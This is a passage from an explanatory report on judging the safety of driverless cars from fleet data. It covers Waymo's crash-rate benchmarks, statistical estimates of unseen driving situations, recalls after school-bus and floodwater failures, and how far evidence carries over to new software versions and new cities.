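Waymo and the human drivers divide their miles very differently between the cities. Weighting the human crash rates by Waymo's share of miles in each city lowers the overall human rate from 4.06 to 3.84 crashes per million miles, which changes the reduction only from 68% to 67%. The difference in city mix therefore explains almost none of the reduction.

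Austin is the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3% above the human rate, but that figure comes from only two crashes in 555,000 miles. The true rate could plausibly be between about 0.4 and 13 crashes per million miles, so the figure doesn't show whether the cars did well or badly in Austin. The overall reduction doesn't show this either, because Austin supplied only 1% of the miles. By June 2026 it accounted for about 8% of Waymo's cumulative miles, so the study's mix of cities is already out of date.

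Teoh and colleagues also compared the conditions in which the crashes happened.

| | Share of Waymo crashes | Share of human crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 25 mph or lower | 48% | 8% |
| Speed limit above 45 mph | 0% | 20% |
| Wet road | 3% | 5% |
| Dark | 41% | 27% |

These figures are shares of crashes, and nobody has published the miles driven in each condition. The high share in the dark could mean that Waymo's cars cope less well at night or that they drive more at night. The human records also lack a speed limit for 24% of crashes. The difference in road speeds is so large that the two groups probably drove on rather different streets, and the researchers could not correct for this without mileage by speed limit.

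### Adjusting the human benchmark to the fleet

Waymo's own researchers have tried to correct for where the cars drive. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, leave the fleet's record as it is and weight the human one. They divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and calculate the human crash rate in each. They then average those rates in proportion to the miles that Waymo's cars drove there:

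adjusted benchmark = sum of (Waymo miles in cell × human crash rate in cell) ÷ total Waymo miles

The result estimates how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as the fleet. Using 21.9 million Waymo miles up to June 2024, the researchers found that the adjustment changed the human rate by the following amounts, depending on how severe a crash had to be to count:

| | Change in the human crash rate |
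|---|---|
| San Francisco, by location | 10% to 47% higher |
| Maricopa County (Phoenix), by location | 12% to 20% higher |
| Los Angeles, by location | 7% lower to 34% higher |
| San Francisco, by time of day | 2% lower to 16% higher |

A higher human benchmark makes the fleet look safer. If the fleet's crash rate is half the unadjusted human rate, raising the benchmark by 20% changes the reduction from 50% to 58%. The adjustment follows from where Waymo's cars drive, although the company has an obvious interest in the result. The cars concentrate on commercial areas and the routes between dense districts, while human drivers cover more residential streets.

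The area chosen for the comparison can matter even more. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland, although Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself. They estimated the human injury crash rate there at 1.27 per million miles, slightly below the 1.33 in Phoenix. In Waymo's benchmark, the San Francisco rate is more than three times the Phoenix rate. The two sources count injury crashes differently, but much of the disagreement probably arises because they cover different areas. The 35% reduction the study reported for San Francisco may therefore be too low.

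Chen and colleagues could adjust for place or time but not both at once, and their time-of-day figures relied on San Francisco mileage estimates from 2016. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, later used a new source of human mileage data to address this. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) summarises the results for 127 million driverless miles. Between midnight and 4 am, human crash rates are 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times at weekends. Only 1.5% of human mileage falls in those hours, while the share for Waymo's cars is about four times as large.

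If 6% of the fleet's miles fall between midnight and 4 am, when the human crash rate is four times the average, matching the hours raises the human benchmark by roughly 14%. Waymo reports 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, using a benchmark matched for place, day and hour. The hours between 8 pm and 4 am account for 189 of the 359.

Fatal crash rates vary even more by place. On surface streets, human drivers' rate of involvement in fatal crashes is 8.4 times as high in Memphis as in Boston. The national average would overstate the risk in Boston about threefold and understate it in Memphis by the same factor, so a company moving from one city to the other would need a new benchmark.

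### What weighting cannot repair

An assessor can weight only by attributes recorded for both the log and the planned service. The fleet's 10,000 km of wet nights might all have been in light rain. If so, and if heavy rain at night will make up 2% of the service, the fleet has no experience of that 2%, and the assessor could no longer claim the bound of 30 failures per million km once the operator recorded rain intensity. Splitting a condition in two can never improve the bound, because n ÷ q for at least one of the parts will be no higher than it was for the whole.

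An operator therefore has a reason to keep its categories broad, so an assessor needs a rule for how finely to divide them. Wiesbrock suggests dividing a class until the system is likely to have the same failure rate throughout each part, but admits that testers can hardly do this systematically. Engineers can at least divide a class wherever they know of a reason for the system to behave differently, such as water on a camera lens.

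Operators choose the routes, which causes a related problem. If the fleet's dispatchers kept cars off a difficult junction, or called them in whenever a storm got worse, the logged wet nights would be easier than those in the planned service. Weighting by ten would then count the easy nights ten times. The cells in Chen and colleagues' benchmark have the same limitation on a smaller scale, since one cell can contain both a busy avenue and a quiet back street. An operator can reduce the problem by logging which trips it refused, rerouted or cut short, and why.

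Other gaps concern who was in the car. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, nobody was on board, so there were fewer people to injure. Having fewer occupants accounts for some of the 81% reduction they found in injury crashes, but they could not say how much, because no mileage figures separate occupied cars from empty ones.

For other companies, even the total mileage is missing. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage in enough detail. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing what share of each group's crashes is of each type. This method covers every company that files federal reports, but it cannot show whether any of them crashes more or less often than people do, because a company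 that halved every type of crash would still have the same mix.

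## Estimating the situations not yet seen

The hypothetical fleet's operator knows that its log contains no snow. The log may also lack situations that nobody thought to list, and neither a coverage score nor a set of weights can reveal them. The operator can still estimate how often its cars will meet such situations, even though it can't predict what they will be.

A situation that arises on average once per million kilometres has a 37% chance of being absent from a million-kilometre record, by the same calculation as for failures. The fleet has therefore probably met any particular situation of this kind. But if there are 1,000 such situations, the record will lack about 370 of them. Together, the missing situations arise about 370 times per million kilometres, so the fleet would still meet one of them about every 2,700 kilometres.

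### The Good–Turing estimate

Nobody knows how many rare situations exist, but the number that appear only once in a record can be used to estimate the *unseen probability*, the chance that the next observation is of a type absent from the record. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and I. J. Good's work at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre.

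Suppose the operator assigns each trip to one type, according to the most unusual thing that happened on it.

1. Imagine that the fleet makes one more trip after the n trips on record. The new trip is a surprise if no other trip among the n + 1 has its type.
2. If the trips are independent and come from the same mix of conditions, their order makes no difference. Each of the n + 1 trips has the same chance of being the only one of its type.
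3. The chance of a surprise on the last trip is therefore the expected number of one-off types among n + 1 trips, divided by n + 1.
4. The operator has only n trips, so it uses those instead:

unseen probability ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of trips

*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) credits Good and Turing with the exact relation in step 3. The substitution in step 4 makes the estimate too high on average, by at most 1/n.

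If 50 types appear exactly once in 100,000 trips, the estimated probability that a trip involves an unseen type is 50 ÷ 100,000, or 0.05%. At 10,000 trips a day, about five trips a day should at first involve something new to the fleet. If another 25 types appear exactly twice, a standard approximation gives that estimate a 95% range of roughly three to seven trips a day.

A guarantee that holds for every possible mix of types is much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimator's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n. For 100,000 trips, that means a typical error of 0.25 percentage points, five times the estimate. But the worst case arises when one-offs make up a large share of all trips, which is not true of this log.

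An unseen situation is not necessarily dangerous. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) gives a formula that splits a system's overall accuracy into its accuracy on well-sampled situations and on poorly sampled ones, each weighted by how often they occur. The same split works for failures. If the cars fail on one in ten of the 0.05% of trips with a new situation, this adds one failure per 20,000 trips overall, or one every two days. To keep that contribution below one failure per million trips, the cars would have to fail on fewer than one in 500 of the trips with a new situation.

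### How categories and sampling change the estimate

The fleet's table has four types, each with thousands of kilometres, so no type was seen only once and the formula gives a zero probability of encountering an unseen type. If the operator instead described each trip by its exact route, weather and traffic, every trip would be unique and the estimate would be 100%. The estimate is useful only if the types separate situations that the system might handle differently.

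Pal and colleagues show that dividing data into finer types quickly leaves many types with few examples. They cut movement-sensor recordings of two people into 1,533 five-second windows. Describing each window by activity alone gave 14 types. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78, with more of the data in types that had few examples. In a still finer description of wearable data, about 95% of the data belonged to types with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and take this as a sign that the method is general. This is weak evidence, because choosing finer or coarser types could have changed either figure. They also calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give a type with no examples a probability of zero, so the 95% covers only types with one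 to four examples and doesn't estimate how often unseen types occur.

The windows in their recordings are also not independent. A new window starts every 2.5 seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap by half, and a single brief movement can appear in two of them and no longer count as a one-off. Similarly, 200 cars driving through the same storm could all log the same flooded street. Such clusters make the estimate of the unseen probability too low.

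The operator can reduce the problem by counting days instead of trips. Suppose the fleet has run for 500 days and 100 types of situation each occurred on only one day. The operator should expect about 100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 new types a day, or one every five days. This estimate accounts for clusters within a day but not for an unusually dry year. It also doesn't apply to a new city, where the mix of situations will be different.

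### Testing whether a collection of scenarios is complete

Researchers have applied a related calculation, the *coupon collector's problem*, to driving data. In this problem, a collector buys packets that each contain one random coupon until the set is complete. With 100 equally common coupons, this takes about 519 packets on average, and a 95% chance of completing the set requires about 760. Rare coupons largely determine the total. If one coupon appears in only one packet in 10,000, the collector needs about 30,000 packets for a 95% chance of finding that one coupon.

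*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) follows an approach by Hauer and colleagues that treats categories of traffic scenario as the coupons in the coupon collector's problem. Checking that the data contain every known category cannot reveal an unknown one, so the method assumes that an undiscovered category occurs with some frequency p and calculates how many scenarios would be enough to find it at a chosen level of confidence. A dataset of that size should contain every category more common than p.

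A cautious version of the calculation allows for as many as 1/p categories at that frequency, since any more would add up to over 100%. At 95% confidence it requires

number of scenarios = ln(20 ÷ p) ÷ p

A record needs about 122,000 scenarios before it should contain every type that occurs at least once in 10,000. By the same calculation, the 100,000 trips in the earlier example should include every type more common than one trip in 8,300. A service running 10,000 trips a day would meet a type that common more than once a day, so the test provides very little information about types the service would meet once a month.

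The two methods can be combined. The Good–Turing estimate is that one trip in 2,000 will be of an unseen type. If each unseen type occurs on fewer than one trip in 8,300, there must be at least five unseen types, and there could be thousands.

Industry has not settled on a test of this kind. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) studied practitioners at several companies. They keep adding scenarios from road data and generators, but reported no established method for deciding when they have enough. De Gelder and colleagues also leave the completeness of driving data to future research.

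### The heavy-tail argument

The number of unseen types determines how much an operator gains by fixing the problems it finds. Koopman (2018) illustrates this with two imaginary fleets that each meet one unsafe surprise per million miles. The first fleet faces 100 kinds of surprise, each arising once per 100 million miles, and the second faces 100,000 kinds, each arising once per 100 billion miles. If surprises arise at random, the two fleets would discover them as follows.

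| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds discovered after 10 million miles | about 10 | about 10 |
| After 100 million miles | 63 | 100 |
| After 200 million miles | 86 | 200 |
| After 1 billion miles | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once in 1 billion miles | probably none | 990 |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind discovered | probably no surprises left | 1.01 million |

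The second fleet has a *heavy tail*, meaning that much of its risk comes from many kinds of event that are each very rare. Its engineers fix 995 problems, which increases the distance between surprises by 1%. Koopman warns in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), that such a tail could make it impossible to make vehicles safe just by driving them and fixing each failure.

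To find out which kind of tail it has, an operator can plot the number of distinct surprises against miles driven. The curve flattens if the tail is light and keeps climbing if it is heavy. Its slope is approximately the number of kinds seen once divided by the miles driven, which is the Good–Turing estimate again. The curves look the same early on, since both fleets make about ten discoveries in their first 10 million miles. The operator must also keep its categories fixed and draw a separate curve for each city, because moving to a new city would produce a burst of discoveries even with a light tail.

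Koopman's second fleet is an extreme case, and his slides put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" for the real world. The calculation also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If the 100,000 kinds fell into 1,000 families of 100, and fixing one member fixed its whole family, a billion miles would reveal about 63% of the families, and fixing those would raise the distance between surprises to 2.7 million miles. Koopman accepts that engineers can use road data to imagine whole classes of unusual situation. How far fixes generalise therefore matters as much as the number of surprises, and an operator should test each fix on related situations not used to develop it.

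### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In Texas, as in other US states, drivers must stop when a school bus shows flashing red lights and extends its stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. In late 2025 Waymo's driverless cars began driving on too soon after stopping for school buses. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

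Waymo's software already had a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and make the car move off. Waymo widely deployed the release in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September.

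Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding two million a week, according to NHTSA figures in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that rate, it would have had about 120 million by late September. In January 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said the fleet encountered school buses thousands of times a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

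The fleet had therefore encountered this situation before, and the developers had designed for it. The release lacked a check that caught the new conflict between waiting for a bus and getting out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault over about seven weeks. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 encounters a week, that is fewer than one citation per 1,000 encounters. Not every violation leads to a citation, but even if violations were several times as common as citations, a hundred random tests could easily have missed the fault.

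Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and reported no collisions from the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by January, including some after the recall. It also reports nine in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of those happened before the August release, that release cannot explain them.

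A later violation, in Austin on 12 January 2026, followed a remote assistant's error. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up pupils, then prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. The morning was clear and dry, so the hypothetical fleet would have logged the event under dry days, its best-covered condition.

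Waymo was also still gathering data on the buses. It met the Austin district in December to discuss collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026).

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The number of stopped school buses the cars met since March would be much better evidence than the number of months.

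### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed, and drove on. The flood swept it into a creek, and it was recovered four days later, according to local coverage cited in Landymore's *Waymo Admits Its Robotaxis Have a Small Issue With Driving Into Floodwaters*.

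Waymo's fleet had by then driven at least 200 million miles, according to The New Republic. The recall covered 3,791 cars, some built as early as March 2022, so the fault had probably been present for much of that distance without causing a serious accident.

Floods had also been foreseen. The software could recognise the water but had no rule to stop for it on faster roads. Waymo had been warned a few weeks earlier, when another of its cars got stuck at a flooded crossing in San Antonio. In a Good–Turing count, that event might have been a type seen only once. Each such event should be examined individually as well as counted, because the same situation can soon return in a worse form.

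Waymo responded on the day of the accident by restricting when and where its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. This narrowed the ODD but did not enable the cars to stop for floodwater. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several cars stalled in November 2026 when heavy rain flooded the city's streets. Floods therefore still caused the cars trouble, although the stalls do not show that the restrictions failed, because the recall concerned faster roads.

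Waymo made two more recalls that year. In July it reported that its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed, either because they failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). In November it recalled cars that had driven into closed freeway lanes (Chen, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, 2026).

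These recalls are weak evidence of a heavy tail. They give only four data points, Waymo was expanding into new places at the same time, and construction zones and closed lanes could count as one type or two. Buses, floods and roadworks are also familiar situations. The recalls are better evidence that a system can recognise a familiar situation and still respond badly.

### Monitoring for new situations in service

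An operator that has estimated its unseen probability can check the estimate once service begins. If it expects five trips a day with a new type of situation and one day records 15, chance is a very unlikely explanation. The operator should look for a change in the software, the season or the area served. It should also have people review the new cases, since an automatic classifier may assign an unfamiliar scene to a familiar category.

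As well as counting new types, the operator has to track how often the system responds wrongly to each familiar type, separately for each software version. That count would not have revealed the school-bus fault, because school buses were already familiar. Waymo's engineers found the fault while investigating a rise in the rate at which cars passed buses with the stop arm out. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in the eight weeks between the first known event and the last update. The flood restrictions took effect the same day, which is a good reason to restrict service while engineers work on a fix.

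Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose a monitor that runs inside a self-parking car. Engineers trace each hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, back to measurable conditions such as fog, rain and light. They then build a Bayesian network to model how these conditions, along with the quality of the software's data and testing, affect the chance of correct behaviour. During operation, sensor readings update the network, which gives a current estimate of safety and its uncertainty.

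This approach can warn of a bad combination of known conditions, but it cannot respond to a condition that the engineers left out of the network. The ODD boundaries, which the researchers refined using simulations, also need checking. One resulting rule takes the car out of its ODD when the vehicle lighting is brighter, which could reflect glare or an artifact of the simulated data.

A monitor also needs to trigger a useful response. The San Antonio car detected the danger but only slowed down, and the Austin car asked for help but got the wrong answer. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman sees remote assistance as the unexpected solution for rare situations but wants the industry to take its effectiveness seriously. An operator could measure its effectiveness by sending remote assistants recorded scenes with known answers and counting their mistakes.

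The assistants also need enough capacity for surprises that affect many cars at once, such as a power cut that turns off the traffic lights. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman's objection to a company that is satisfied when 98% of its cars cope. In a fleet of 1,000, the other 2% is 20 cars, and a control room staffed for five new situations a day would have to deal with all of them at the same time.

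## When earlier experience carries over to new software, places and operating modes

The hypothetical fleet drove its million kilometres in one city with one version of its software. The operator will soon want to install an update and open a service in a second city. The old record applies in full only if three things stay the same:

- the system, including its software, sensors and vehicle
- the demands on it, both in kind and in frequency
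- the means of detecting failures

It is easy to forget that the number of recorded incidents depends on how they are detected. If a fleet's operator learned of scrapes only from passengers' complaints in the first year, it could record none that year and many in the second simply because mechanics had started to inspect the cars.

When the software, place or operating mode changes, the old record is no longer a sample of the operation the assessor wants to predict, but it may still be relevant. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that small changes can radically reduce reliability but rarely do. The hard part is quantifying how much relevance the old record has lost.

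### Proven in use and service history

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, lets developers use past operation as evidence, which it calls *proven in use*. According to Salako and colleagues, the evidence must come from an identical system under identical conditions, a rule they say could reasonably be called too strict. At the standard's most demanding level, a function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. By the zero-failure formula, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure.

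ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, allows the argument for a component whose design and conditions of use are identical or very close to those of one already in service. At its highest level, it requires 1.2 billion hours without an incident that could have violated a safety goal. That is enough to show, with only 70% confidence, that the rate is no more than one incident per billion hours. If each car runs for 300 hours a year, 1.2 billion hours is four million car-years.

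DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, calls this kind of evidence *product service history* and doesn't set a fixed number of hours. The developer has to justify the length of service, show that the earlier conditions resemble the new ones, and account for changes made to the software during that service. The developer also has to show that its problem reporting was good enough, because a history with no reported errors is weak evidence if nobody was recording them.

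These rules work poorly for software that developers retrain every few weeks. Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres a month and its developers retrain the software every month. If only the current version's distance counts, the upper bound on the failure rate never falls below 3 failures per million kilometres, even after ten years without a failure.

With conventional software, engineers can often list the lines they changed and argue that the rest will behave as before. Retraining machine-learned software can alter millions of numerical settings at once, so training it on new pictures of roadworks could change how it responds to cyclists. A change to one function can also impair another, as happened with Waymo's cars around stopped school buses.

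Parts that stay the same can keep more of their record. For example, the code of a simple emergency-stop system might stay the same through twenty retrainings of the learned software. But Zhao and colleagues note that changing the learned software also changes which errors the stop system has to catch, so it may still face new demands. The operator can also base its argument on the quality of its update process. Bloomfield and colleagues provide a template with separate claims that the agreed changes are adequate, that the developers have implemented and deployed them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound.

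### Forecasting from a series of versions

A developer that updates often has a long series of versions to study. *Software reliability growth models* assume that engineers try to fix the fault behind each failure. The models use the distances between past failures to estimate how fast the software is improving, then extend that trend to predict the distance to the next failure.

Zhao and colleagues applied a toolset of eight such models to Waymo's California disengagement reports, which covered 51 months of testing and 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, the models forecast the median distance to the next one. The reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed each month's disengagements at random points within its mileage, then repeated this to see whether the random placement affected the results.

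The models disagreed, and their assumptions did not show which one to trust, so the researchers checked the forecasts against what had happened. If a model is well calibrated, half of the actual distances should be shorter than its predicted median, and a tenth should be shorter than its predicted 10th percentile. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Correcting each model for its past bias brought the forecasts closer together and gave a best estimate of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

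Zhao and colleagues find such forecasts useful for planning tests, but not for deciding whether a car meets a very low limit on serious failures. The forecast for the latest version assumes that the latest change followed the trend. If that change made the software far worse, the forecast would not reflect this until the next failure, which might take a few thousand miles for disengagements but could take many millions for deaths.

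### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

Engineers normally release a new version because they believe it is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out how much that belief is worth. In their simplest case, the assessor knows that the old system fails on a fraction p of demands and has confidence c that the new one is no worse. The highest expected failure probability for the new system is then

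(1 − c) + c × p

If the old system fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and the assessor is 99% confident that the replacement is at least as good, the worst-case probability that the replacement fails on a demand is about 1 in 100. Nearly all of that comes from the 1% chance that the replacement is worse. The assessor has not said how much worse it could be, so the calculation assumes that it would fail every time. Littlewood and colleagues call this assumption extreme, and testing the new system quickly rules out a failure rate that high.

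If an assessor were certain that the new system is no worse than the old, the figure would fall to p. Even then, reusing the old system's probabilities for the new one could make the assessment too optimistic. Suppose the old system's probability of failure per demand is equally likely to be 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000, and the new system passes 100 tests. If the assessor reuses those probabilities, the tests practically rule out 1 in 10, which leaves an expected failure probability of about 1 in 1,000. But if the old system's failure probability was 1 in 10, the new system's might be 1 in 100. A system that fails that often has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, so the tests are much weaker evidence against it. The expected failure probability is then about 1 in 280.

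The strength of a claim of improvement depends on its grounds. Among those that Salako and colleagues consider are:

- *An added safety monitor.* If an independent monitor can only make the system safer, the new version should fail only in situations where the old one also failed. This gives very high confidence, though additions of this kind have occasionally backfired.
- *Removed defects.* Fixes sometimes introduce new faults, so confidence should depend on how often similar fixes have reduced reliability in the past.
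- *Better development methods.* These tend to produce better systems, but any one system may be an unusually poor result of a good process.

Retraining is more like the last two. If 5 of an operator's last 100 retrainings made the software less safe, 95% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the next one will not.

Salako and colleagues then use conservative Bayesian inference to calculate how much new driving the old record can replace. Their example is a car moving from City A to City B, but the same mathematics applies to a change of version. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets its goal of one death per 10 billion miles in each city, and 95% confident that it is no less safe in City B than in City A. The claim is that the death rate in City B is at most one per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, with 95% confidence. Their formula gives these requirements:

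| Miles without a death in City A | Miles without a death needed in City B |
|---|---|
| Ignored, with City B assessed alone | 75 million |
| 75 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

Before the driving starts, the assessor has a 10% doubt that the car meets its goal in City B. The assessor is also 95% confident that the car is no safer in City A than in City B, so at most half of this doubt can come from the possibility that it is. The rest must come from the possibility that the car misses its goal in City B and is at least as unsafe in City A, which incident-free driving in City A can rule out.

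If the assessor were only 80% confident that City B is no worse, the whole 10% doubt about the goal could come from the possibility that the car is excellent in City A and dangerous in City B. No amount of driving in City A would then reduce the requirement. In this example, the miles driven in City A help only if the assessor is more than 90% confident that City B is no worse, because 90% is the confidence held in the goal.

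The requirement eventually rises again because ten billion clean miles suggest that the car is even better in City A than its goal. The assessor has stated nothing that rules out a car that is almost perfect in City A but unsafe in City B, and the long record makes this far-fetched worst case relatively more likely. An assessor who reaches this point should look for evidence that good performance in one city goes with good performance in the other.

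### The first flight of Ariane 5

Unchanged software can fail because its surroundings have changed. Ariane 5, a European rocket, broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that was practically the same as on Ariane 4, where it had worked.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. One function aligned the system before launch by calculating which way was down and which was north. On Ariane 4, the function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without repeating the alignment, which would take 45 minutes or more. Launch teams used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the developers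 kept it so that the two rockets would have software in common.

The function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold a number above 32,767. Ariane 4's early trajectory kept the value below this limit, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast.

Engineers had looked for conversions that could overflow, found seven variables at risk, and protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this reasoning.

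The failure took less than three seconds:

1. At 36.7 seconds after the start of main-engine ignition, the conversion overflowed in the back-up unit, which shut down as its specification required.
2. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which had identical hardware and software, shut down for the same reason.
3. The active unit sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated the data as flight measurements.
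4. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned too sharply into the airflow, began to break up at about 39 seconds, and triggered its self-destruct system.

The same type of unit had never failed this way on Ariane 4, because the failure could not occur on that rocket's trajectory. A thousand more Ariane 4 flights would have provided no evidence about how the unit would behave at larger values of the horizontal bias.

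A ground test described by the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board could have exposed the problem. Testers would have fed the unit simulated acceleration signals for the planned Ariane 5 flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran this test, mainly because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The project had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the original software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

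The Board recommended that reviewers identify the code's hidden assumptions about the range of each value and check them against the restrictions on the equipment's use. The hypothetical fleet's operator could make a similar comparison before entering a new city. If the cars have never driven above 60 km/h and the new city has 90 km/h roads, the comparison would reveal a gap that does not appear in a table of wet and dry kilometres. Learned software has no single numerical limit like the one in Ariane, so the operator would also have to test its performance at the new speeds.

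### Opening in a new city

Before using the old record in a second city, the operator has to identify what is new there, such as trams, unfamiliar signals or roads that flood. It has no relevant exposure to those situations. For the familiar ones, it has to recalculate the failure bound with the new city's operational profile:

| Conditions | Share of service in a rainy city | Share of service in a desert city |
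|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 30% | 60% |
| Dry night | 20% | 38% |
| Wet day | 20% | 1% |
| Wet night | 30% | 1% |
| Upper bound on failures per million km | 90 | 16 |

The same million clean kilometres support a claim more than five times as strong in the desert city. Both bounds also assume that a wet night is equally difficult everywhere, which may be false if one city has better drainage or street lighting. The operator needs some local driving in each condition to check this assumption.

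Evidence carries over more easily from hard conditions to easy ones than the other way round. Salako and colleagues show that if the failure probability for each type of demand stays the same, and the new environment contains fewer of the difficult types, the overall failure probability cannot be higher. To use this result, the operator has to know which types are difficult for its own system.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply this reasoning to a car that stays in the same city but moves from winter to summer. Adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of the total, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse. For a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 scenarios, they find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones.

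Their confidence levels look too high, though. With 200 clean summer scenarios, they report that adding the 1,000 winter ones raises the worst-case confidence from 84% to about 90%. But an assessor could hold all of their stated beliefs and divide the probability as follows: 70% for a car that meets its goal of one failure in 10,000 in both seasons, and 10% each for a car that

- is perfect in winter but just misses the claim in summer
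- just misses the claim in both seasons
- always fails in winter but meets the goal in summer

Updating these probabilities on the same 1,200 clean scenarios gives 85%, so 90% cannot be the worst case. The same check supports the exchange rate better, with the 1,000 winter scenarios equivalent to about 160 summer ones.

Waymo's move into Austin shows how slowly a local record becomes informative. At their average crash rate in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, its cars would be expected to have 0.7 crashes over the 555,000 Austin miles in the IIHS comparison, with a 15% chance of two or more. They had two, which is compatible with the same crash rate as in the other cities but also with a much higher one. If the cars had driven 1.8 million miles in Austin with the same two crashes, Waymo could have claimed with 95% confidence that their crash rate was no higher than the local human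 rate. Waymo has since driven far more than that in the city.

Tesla's expansion has been faster and harder to assess. Understanding Robots reports that its driverless fleet in Texas had only about 25 cars in April 2026. By October Tesla had registered 578 Model Y cars for its robotaxi service in the state, up from 181 at the end of July, though nobody outside the company knows how many ran without a supervisor inside. It had also registered 158 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals, and was running a growing number of driverless cars in Florida. The newsletter treats the expansion as a credible sign that Tesla believes its technology is safe enough, but says good data on the cars' safety record are not yet available. Without mileage by city, outsiders cannot check how well the Texas record matches driving in Florida.

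An operator can limit the risk by expanding in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes *confidence bootstrapping*, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative estimate of the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period. Safe driving in one stage then provides evidence for the next. The stages should enlarge the operating area as well as the fleet, because success on a few chosen routes may not carry over even to other parts of the same city.

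### Miles with a safety driver
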